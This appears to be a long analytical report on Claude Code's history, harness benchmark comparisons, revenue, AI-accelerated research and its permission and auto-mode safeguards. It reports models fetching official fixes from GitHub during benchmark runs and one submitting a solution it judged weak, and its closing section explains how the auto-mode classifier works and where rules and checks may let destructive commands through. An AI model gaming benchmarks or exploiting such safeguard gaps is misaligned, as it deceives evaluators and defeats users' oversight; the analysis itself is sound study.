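| Skills | October 2025 | Five of the seven other original harnesses by April 2026 | Six months at most |
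| Hooks with Claude Code's names | Mid-2025 | Codex between April and July 2026 | Nine to twelve months |
| Built-in sandbox for three operating systems | Optional sandbox only | Codex and Gemini CLI | None; rivals led |

Barbaste and colleagues write that a competitive advantage in this field now has a half-life of weeks. Claude Code's hooks kept their advantage much longer than that, if they were as distinctive in April as the study reports. But rivals may simply have seen no hurry to copy them. OpenAI, for example, already had rules in Codex for blocking commands, which do part of the same job.

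The length of Anthropic's lead also doesn't show how much time a rival saved by copying. Suppose Anthropic releases a feature in month 0 and a rival copies it in month 10. If the rival would otherwise have built its own version in month 14, copying saved it four months. If it would have finished in month 10 anyway, copying saved no time. The lead is ten months in both cases. Only the rival's engineers might know which is closer to the truth.

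Claude Code probably contributed almost nothing to the basic coding agent, since four others had the loop in 2024. Its effect on terminal agents is harder to judge. By February 2025 Cursor and Copilot had shown that programmers wanted agents, models were good enough to run them, and a small team could write a harness quickly. OpenAI and Google would probably have released terminal agents by autumn 2025 without Claude Code's example, which suggests that it sped up their releases by between zero and six months. This estimate would be too low if Claude Code's success persuaded their managers to invest.

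Hooks would have come too, because web frameworks and build systems have used the same idea for decades. Skills are less obvious, though users were already putting instructions in plain text files with Aider's conventions file and CLAUDE.md. Without Anthropic, each company would more likely have chosen its own names and formats. That happened with project instructions, where Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex and Cursor each began with a different file. Developers coped by making their harnesses look for several files. Hermes, for example, checks for its own file, then AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and Cursor's. Competing skills formats would have been about as much of a nuisance, and would probably have delayed shared skills by a few months.

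## Whether the protocol and the harness raise what a model can do

Rivals copied Claude Code's hooks, skills and plugin formats, but that does not show the features make an agent more capable. Since 2025, researchers have often compared the same model in different harnesses, with results ranging from no measurable difference to nearly double the score. Much of that range comes from which harness they compared with Claude Code, how many tasks they ran and how they graded the answers.

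### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates models by their time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The agent usually needs much less time. The estimates are rough. On an older set of tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

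METR takes most of its measurements in two general-purpose harnesses. One is a plain ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, one subagent gives advice before every action, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated one. Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned Claude Code and Codex for their own models, so sceptics expected them to do much better. In February 2026 METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier runs of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

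METR compared the harnesses by bootstrapping, which meant redrawing its sample of tasks at random many times and recalculating both horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redrawn samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Preliminary measurements suggest that METR had used the better of its own two harnesses for each model, so the products faced a slightly harder comparison than they would have against an arbitrary simple loop.

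METR also tested whether Claude Code had run short of tokens by raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. The transcripts suggest a different handicap. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who did not exist, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to its end, found that its solution was weak, and submitted it anyway. People who use these products often check on the work, but no one does so in METR's tasks. The harnesses may therefore help more when a programmer is present than when the agent works alone.

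Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had shown no major improvement either. The measurements are so noisy that a gain of a quarter or a third could easily go unnoticed. METR concludes only that the harness doesn't make "a huge difference".

### The same agent run twice

An unchanged agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to six points across ten runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used this variation as their control. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the harness of about 100 lines, then repeated many of the runs. Their experiment compares harnesses on the same model, which mini-SWE-agent's self-reported scores did not.

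On the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses did best with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. Switching harnesses changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one harness. Four of the models also attempted the other 445 tasks that the researchers could score, and on these Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than in mini-SWE-agent (0.4 to 3.9). It had no such advantage on the 45 hardest tasks, where it passed 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

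The choice of harness did affect some models' scores. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small Chinese model, scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The lower scores coincided with replies that hit the limit on output length, which OpenCode does not continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Costs also varied, with the most expensive harness costing less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models and three to four times as much for another.

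Other experiments from 2026 also mostly found that a vendor's harness gives its own model little or no reliable advantage. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared vendors' harnesses with Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its maker's harness than in Inspect, while the Chinese model GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its maker's harness. The differences for Claude, GPT and Qwen were not clearly distinguishable from zero. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of three benchmarks but scored below OpenHands on the third, Terminal-Bench. Codex never gave GPT its highest score.

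*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested whether a more elaborate harness helps on long tasks by running three models on 36 AI research and development tasks in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in each model's native harness. The best of three attempts varied little between harnesses, and the models kept the same ranking. The average attempt varied more, especially for the Chinese model Kimi, which was steadier outside Claude Code.

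### Results that point the other way

The most striking result in Claude Code's favour comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of published papers from their code and data. Opus 4.5 scored 42% when the Princeton-based team that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested it in CORE-Agent, their standard harness for the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in Claude Code, and it scored 78%, as the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* in December 2025. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a cost of $87 for Carlini's run, against $153 and $169 for the two runs of Opus 4.5 that scored 42%.

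The team suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, might hinder stronger ones. A later test counts against the second explanation, at least for Claude. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected errors in 15 of the benchmark's tasks, closed shortcuts in 20 and added ten new tasks. On this version, the newer Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent and all but three of the 39 in Claude Code.

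Scores on software tasks also differ between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites independent monitoring in which GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 11 points when only the harness changed.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data on 18 models. In the strongest cases, changing the harness cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about a hundredfold. After allowing for cost and the difficulty of each benchmark, they found that the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. However, they mostly compared harnesses written for one benchmark with the leaderboard's general-purpose harness, in which the model acts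 by writing Python code, and they warn that a different baseline would give different results. The analysis also provides little evidence about Claude Code, because the leaderboard's page on that product lists only four Claude models on a single benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard.

The statistical analysis in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) produced the opposite ranking, with the gap between the best and worst models 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. The adjustment for cost may explain part of the disagreement. Expensive models tend to be better, so holding spending constant removes some of the credit that would otherwise go to the model.

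The clearest evidence of a large effect came from GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing and file reading. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses: a ReAct loop, a team of planner, actor and rater, and one in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a technical fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting those attempts as failures reduces it to 14 points. GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions Opus depended on it more than the smaller Claude models did.

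The three harnesses did not include Claude Code or Codex, and Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Those two gave Opus almost equal gains over ReAct, so the tools they shared could account for much of the 28 points.

### Why the answers differ

The table sets out the comparisons between a vendor's harness and a simpler or more general one.

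| Source | Test | Model | Other harness | Vendor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Time horizon | Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code, no clear difference |
| METR | Time horizon | GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex, no clear difference |
| Liu and Han | SWE-bench Verified, 391 tasks | Opus 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent, 93.1% | Claude Code, 95.1% |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.5 | Standard harness, 45.9% | Claude Code, 55.4% |
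| *CORE-Bench Hard* | Original version | Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent, 51.1% | Claude Code, 42.2% |
| *CORE-Bench Hard* | Original version | Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent, 42.2% | Claude Code, 77.8% |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Corrected version | Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent, 82.1% | Claude Code, 89.7% |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Corrected version | Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent, 100% | Claude Code, 92.3% |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Corrected version | GPT-5.4 | CORE-Agent, 51.3% | Codex, 94.9% |

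The choice of comparison harness matters most. The largest gaps in the table all involve CORE-Agent, which suits some models badly. GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points lower in it than in Codex. The same model scored 84.6% in OpenCode, although with a higher reasoning setting. Sometimes a low score is due only to the connection between the harness and the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

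Small samples account for some of the rest. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, and the leaderboard lists one run of each Claude agent. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. CORE-Agent's nine-point advantage with Opus 4.1 is four tasks, which could be chance. Claude Code's 36-point advantage with Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is much too large to be chance.

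Grading explains part of that larger gap. The leaderboard's team found that its automatic grader had rejected correct answers from Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The team checked the answers by hand, removed one impossible task and raised the score from 78% to 95%. The leaderboard shows no hand-checked score for the CORE-Agent runs, so Claude Code's 95% and CORE-Agent's 42% reflect different grading standards. On the corrected benchmark, the gap between the two harnesses fell below eight points and their confidence intervals overlapped, even though Opus 4.5 had its reasoning mode on only in Claude Code.

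Grading can also overstate an agent's ability. In Liu and Han's early runs, before they cut off web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. A harness with better web tools would have looked more capable in that test simply because its agents could find the answers more easily.

The effect of a harness depends on the model and on what counts as success. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models' results varied less between harnesses when success meant a score of at least 0.8 (a correlation of −0.73 between model strength and variation), but not when it meant full marks (+0.16). *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within one benchmark.

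### Which parts of a harness help

Lin and colleagues' work on automatically improving a harness, summarised by Barbaste and colleagues, offers some evidence about which parts matter when a harness does help. Their harness started with a single tool for terminal commands, much like mini-SWE-agent, and reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers tested the components separately, the gains came from tools, long-term memory and middleware, which is code that runs between the model and its tools. The rewritten standing instructions did not help on their own.

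This is hard to reconcile with the finding that Claude Code, with its dozens of tools, barely beats a harness with one. An automatic search can keep only the changes that raise a score, while a company also adds features for other reasons, including safety and convenience. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain with the model held fixed, while token use nearly doubled. They also cite an experiment in which capable models did as well with terminal commands alone as with a larger set of tools, at lower cost. So a good search can probably still improve a poor harness, but most of the differences between Claude Code and a 100-line harness do not show up in scores on these tasks.

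### The time-horizon trend and the effect of training

These comparisons bear on METR's best-known result, that time horizons have steadily lengthened from one generation of models to the next. METR takes most of its measurements in ReAct and Triframe, so Claude Code can't have caused that rise. If Claude Code did give agents abilities that METR's harnesses miss, the true horizons would be longer than the published ones, but the published trend would still come from the models and METR's own methods.

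METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI designed for its coding agent, as on trend too. It estimated the model's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

Claude Code could still have lengthened horizons indirectly, if Anthropic used it to improve later models, as it said at launch that it hoped to do. Training a model for a particular harness can have large effects. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on records of one harness in use. Those models scored as much as 29 points lower when moved to another harness, while untuned models varied far less. The drop reflects how specific such training can be and does not measure how much ability it adds.

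Recent Claude models show no comparable loss. Opus 4.5 did as well in METR's ReAct loop as in Claude Code, and Opus 5.5 did about as well in mini-SWE-agent. These models can use most of what Anthropic's training taught them about working as agents in other harnesses. Training has therefore plausibly caused a good part of the rise in time horizons, because better-trained models would score higher even in METR's simple loop.

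A skill that works in any competent harness could have come from training in any competent harness, including a private one that Anthropic never released, which weakens the case for crediting Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic gains from improving the model and the harness together, but they say their analysis can't show this. To credit the release itself, one would need to know how much Anthropic learned from its customers' sessions that it could not have learned from its own engineers' use or from tasks written for training. Anthropic has not published that comparison.

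### Too many tools in one context

To isolate the protocol's effect, a tester would have to give a model the same functions once through MCP servers and once directly, because function calling can already connect it to the same tools. Benchmarks of MCP tool use normally give every model the same servers and compare how well the models use them, which helps a developer choose a model but can't measure what the protocol adds.

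Researchers have better evidence of MCP's drawbacks. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, from 2025, describes how tools that work well separately can make an agent perform worse when it has them all at once. For example, an agent with a web browser, a terminal and GitHub's MCP server must choose among the three for every step that involves GitHub, and what it does in one may not carry over to the others. If it switches to another branch of the project in the browser, the terminal stays on the old one.

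Microsoft's researchers launched and inspected 1,470 servers. Most had four tools or fewer, but GitHub's had 91 and the largest had 256. At the time, OpenAI advised developers to offer a model fewer than 20 functions at once. Microsoft cites a finding that large sets of tools can lower some models' performance by up to 85%. This was a worst case among 2025 models, and Microsoft expected newer ones to handle large sets better.

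If each tool description takes 200 tokens, GitHub's 91 tools add 18,200 tokens to every request. Over the 41 requests in the earlier example of fixing issue 412, that comes to about 750,000 tokens, on top of the 1.2 million the job already needed. Prompt caching lowers the price, but the descriptions still take up room in the context window. Claude Code's tool lookup, described earlier, avoids most of this overhead.

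Tool results can be a bigger problem than tool descriptions. Half of the tools that Microsoft's researchers tested returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned an average of 557,766, more than fits in GPT-5's context window. Servers also reported errors badly. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results not marked as errors did describe errors. Some messages didn't help the agent correct the error, such as "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs."

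These faults arise partly because an MCP server offers the same tools to every model, which is also what makes the protocol useful. A developer who writes functions for a single application can fit them to its model and test them together. Some of the faults are easy to fix. According to Microsoft, the software company Composio improved tool calling by 47% by flattening complicated arguments into simple lists. Anthropic used an agent to rewrite the descriptions of faulty tools, which cut task completion time by 40%.

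In November 2025 Anthropic's engineers proposed a larger change in a post on code execution with MCP. The model writes a short program that calls the tools, instead of calling each one directly, and reads only the tool descriptions it needs. The program can also filter a long result before the model sees it. In Anthropic's example, this cut the tokens used from 150,000 to 2,000. That is one favourable case, and it measures token use rather than task success.

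Such a saving does more to help an agent finish harder tasks when the agent is close to filling its context window. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which better context management nearly doubled the score of a small model limited to 20,000 tokens of context. For a large model with a million-token window, saving 148,000 tokens would more often lower the bill than let the model complete a harder task.

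## Deployment, revenue and the feedback into AI research

Even if Claude Code adds little to what a given model can do, its popularity could raise frontier capability indirectly and more slowly. Customers pay for the agent, Anthropic spends the money on computing power for better models, and its own staff use the agent to build those models. Rivals who see the revenue may also put more effort into agents. There is evidence for every step, but much of the gain is lost between steps, and some of what remains did not depend on Anthropic selling Claude Code.

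### Users, commits and revenue

Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny built Claude Code as a side project while working in an experimental division of Anthropic, and that engineers across the company used it for months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to use it.

Total user numbers are hard to establish. Anthropic studied a sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, so the user count is only a minimum. OpenAI's head of Codex claimed 20 million weekly users in August 2026, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Internal OpenAI data obtained by CNBC showed about the same number for the company's coding and office-work agents together, so Codex alone may have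 had fewer.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code at 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, or about 2.6 million a week. It also gives a total of 275 million commits a week, but that figure has a different base. Measured against it, Claude Code's share would be less than 1%. Both shares only roughly indicate how much code the agent writes, because a commit can change one character or thousands of lines. If the count relies on the line that credits Claude as co-author, it also misses users who turn that line off.

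Revenue is better documented. Most of the figures are run rates, which scale up a recent period's revenue to a full year. Huxiu traces Claude Code's run rate from February to June. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), DoNews' reprint of the same article, adds weekly estimates from TickerTrends, an outside data tracker. Fortune (2026) gives a figure for Anthropic as a whole for May, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives one for July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the latest figure, from Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

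| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | Claude Code's run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | | About $2.5 billion | Huxiu |
| End of April | | Over $10 billion | Huxiu |
| May | $47 billion | | Fortune |
| June | | Over $14 billion | Huxiu |
| End of July | Over $65 billion | $14.35 billion | Reuters, from one unnamed person; DoNews, from TickerTrends |
| 31 October | About $81 billion | | EconoTimes, from Anthropic's filing |

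If both the unnamed person and TickerTrends were right, Claude Code brought in about 22% of Anthropic's revenue at the end of July. In a second-quarter report, PitchBook (2026), which researches companies for investors, put Claude Code's annual revenue at $2.5 billion, though the true figure was probably several times higher by then. The report also credited Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding.

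Claude Code's growth then slowed sharply. TickerTrends estimated that it grew 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 20.8% for Codex. Anthropic's overall revenue growth also slowed. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, then rose about 47% in the third, to roughly $17 billion, based on quarterly figures in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026).

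ITHome's *Anthropic 高付费客户超 1.19 万家，净收入留存率达 900%* reports from Anthropic's filing that the top 5% of enterprise customers using Claude Code, ranked by spending, spent about 20 times as much in the third quarter as ordinary customers without it. This exaggerates Claude Code's effect, because it compares the heaviest spenders in one group with the average of the other. Companies with large programming teams would have spent more on Claude anyway.

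### From revenue to computing power

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its computing costs almost quadrupled from a year earlier to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, but fell from 201% of revenue to 55%.

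In early 2025, investors paid for much of Anthropic's computing, which cost far more than its sales could cover. Revenue has since taken over much of the cost and has probably made investors more willing to fund expansion. Anthropic raised over $107 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, including a private placement, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is more than six times its third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030.

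Claude Code's share of revenue doesn't justify crediting it with a fifth of all that computing power. Many of its customers would otherwise have paid for Claude through another harness, and Anthropic has to use part of the computing power to serve them. On the other hand, Claude Code may bring in customers who then buy other products. ITHome reports that over half of the customers worth at least $100,000 a year now use both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

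When chips are scarce, extra revenue also buys less computing power than it might seem to. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Anthropic is paying higher prices for computing power, including about $3.1 billion a month to SpaceX. That would be $37 billion a year, or nearly half of the October run rate. If Anthropic outbids another developer for the same chips, its own models may improve faster while the frontier as a whole advances much less. Security concerns can also hold up a new model. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model because of them.

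### How rivals responded

OpenAI has made coding agents much more central to its business. Huxiu reports that OpenAI built Codex into ChatGPT so that the two share the same users, and announced a series of user milestones in July 2026. OpenAI's revenue from businesses grew about 50% in the first part of that quarter, compared with 35% for the whole company. Codex's daily usage rose tenfold between early August and late October, according to Hindustan Times.

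Claude Code's success probably encouraged this. Amodei was surprised by his own engineers' enthusiasm, so outsiders can hardly have known how large the market would be until the product's revenue run rate rose from $2.5 billion to $14 billion in four months. But OpenAI released its terminal agent in April 2025, long before Claude Code earned close to that much, so Claude Code's revenue can't explain why OpenAI entered the market, though it may explain how heavily OpenAI invested later.

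Meta and Microsoft both spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, and Hindustan Times reports that they have more recently been pushing staff towards tools developed in-house. Google's parent, Alphabet, gains from Anthropic's sales because almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Google also invested in the private placement. Some of the money that customers spend on Claude Code therefore goes to companies that train competing models.

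### How much research the agents do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged (accepted) into the company's shared codebase in May. Before Claude Code's preview in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports a share above 90% for September 2026, citing the company's amended filing.

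Such percentages depend heavily on whose code is counted. Amodei had earlier claimed that AI wrote 90% of the code "within Anthropic", then added that this was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. The AI safety group Redwood Research concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that about 90% was right for a minority of teams and that the company-wide average for merged code was more like 50%.

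The amount of code per engineer has risen even faster than Claude's share. Anthropic reported in June that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Its filing puts the figure at more than 45 times for the third quarter. The two may not be strictly comparable, because the first describes a typical engineer and the second is an average, which a few people running many agents could raise a great deal. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The 45-fold figure must overstate it too, since agents can easily produce long programs.

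In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would with no AI. The median answer was four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which helps exclude extra work of little value. But respondents had to estimate their output without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

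To test Claude's research judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real Claude Code sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 was judged better in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview in 64%. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these results do not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative.

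In another experiment, Anthropic had agents work on the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

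In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its research that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in over half of the agent's successful tasks of four to eight hours. The two companies measured different things, and neither result shows how much faster the company's research is going.

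Nor do they show that selling Claude Code contributed, since Anthropic's engineers could have gone on using it in private.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours without AI, with 30 spent writing code, 15 reviewing it, 35 waiting for experiments to run, and 20 choosing experiments and interpreting their results. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any other breakdown. If an agent speeds up only the coding, the other 70 hours remain.

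| Step | Without AI | Writing 8 times faster | Writing 45 times faster | Writing 8 times faster, review doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Reviewing code | 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Waiting for experiments | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Choosing and interpreting | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total hours | 100 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 88.8 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.13 |

This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. With p at 0.3, even instant coding would make the project only 1.43 times faster, which is why raising the coding speedup from eight times to 45 times barely helps.

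The last column allows for agents that write more code than a person would have, leaving more to review. Human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Anthropic now also has Claude check proposed changes. In a retrospective test, it estimated that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

The example is too pessimistic if researchers can work on one project while waiting for another. Only the 65 hours of human time would then matter, and eight times faster coding would cut them to about 39, a speed-up of 1.68. But this requires enough computing power to run all the experiments, and AI companies are short of it. Agents might also make the experiments themselves faster. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Mythos Preview made the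 code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Experts have presumably worked much more on a company's main training code, so there would be less left to gain.

The staff poll can be checked with the same formula. To become four times as productive, a person would need AI to speed up at least 75% of their work. That is plausible for an engineer who mostly writes code, but much less so for a whole laboratory that spends much of its time waiting for experiments. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI, which fits the table better than the poll.

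Software outside the AI companies shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If other steps accounted for the whole difference, coding would be about 36% of the effort behind a release, close to the 30% in the example. This estimate is rough because 180% is the top of a range. The flat downloads suggest a separate loss, in that the extra releases did not attract more users.

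### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A modest speed-up could still matter if each gain led to another. In its filing, Anthropic describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and claims that the computing power it devotes to internal use "compounds these gains". The value of that internal use, at the prices customers would pay, first exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock, in April 2026, and it grew more than 250-fold between January and September. These figures measure how much Anthropic uses Claude, but they are little evidence of what it gains from doing so. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the filing, calls "closing the loop" the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

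Whether gains in AI compound depends on how much further improvement each one produces. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this with elasticities, which measure how much one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. If 10% better AI makes researchers 4% more productive, and 10% more productive researchers make AI 6% better, the elasticities are 0.4 and 0.6, and their product is 0.24. A 10% improvement in AI then leads to a further 2.4%, then about 0.6%, and so on, for a total of roughly 13%. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the one before, and progress would accelerate by itself.

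These figures are only illustrative. Cunningham and colleagues fitted their own models to existing data and estimated that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. They call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", so it is weak evidence about how far away such an acceleration is.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay to the loop. A better agent speeds up research at once, but the faster research produces a better agent only after the company has trained and released a new model. The paper also separates the potential gain from the gain that remains across the whole development process, and allows for progress getting harder as capability advances. In the example above, the potential gain was eight times faster coding, and the overall speedup was 1.36 times.

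Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the loop could also weaken if AI systems became better at improving scores on AI research benchmarks without becoming better at other economically valuable work. This could happen on tasks like Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, where the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance. Anthropic's commercial figures are a better guide to broader usefulness, but they also reflect prices, marketing and the number of customers. A customer who spends more on Claude Code may be using it for harder work or only for more of the same work.

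## Permission prompts, sandboxes and the habit of approving everything

Claude Code can delete anything its user can. At first, Anthropic's main protection was a permission prompt that asked the user to approve most edits and commands before Claude Code carried them out. On 14 August 2026, the company changed the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and most of them run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justified the change largely by arguing that people had stopped reading the prompts. Current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

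### One command through the checks

Suppose the model is partway through fixing issue 412, concludes that its edits have made matters worse, and calls Bash with `git reset --hard`. The command returns the project's files to the last commit and discards every change since then, including any the user made by hand.

Claude Code compares the command with the user's permission rules, which match commands by their text. A deny rule for `git reset` blocks it in every mode, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets it run at once. Allow rules can easily be too broad. Someone tired of approving `git status` might allow every command that begins with `git`, including the reset. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest allow rules, such as those for any shell command or any Python script. Anthropic's list of these doesn't include rules for git, so the broad git rule would apparently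 still allow the reset.

A hook can also block or approve the command. But neither a hook nor an allow rule can approve an `rm` command that Claude Code recognises as an attempt to delete the home folder or another critical location. Anthropic warns that this check misses some commands.

If no rule or hook decides whether a command can run, the next step depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the user reads the command and decides. In auto mode, the command goes to the classifier, which by default is Claude Sonnet 5 with a long list of rules. The classifier receives the user's messages, CLAUDE.md and the agent's earlier tool calls, except reads and searches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it does not receive the agent's own explanations, because they might persuade it to approve, or tool results, because they might contain a prompt injection.

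For a reset, Claude Code also checks whether the project has uncommitted work and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier treats `git reset --hard` as destroying that work and blocks it unless the user has approved that specific action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

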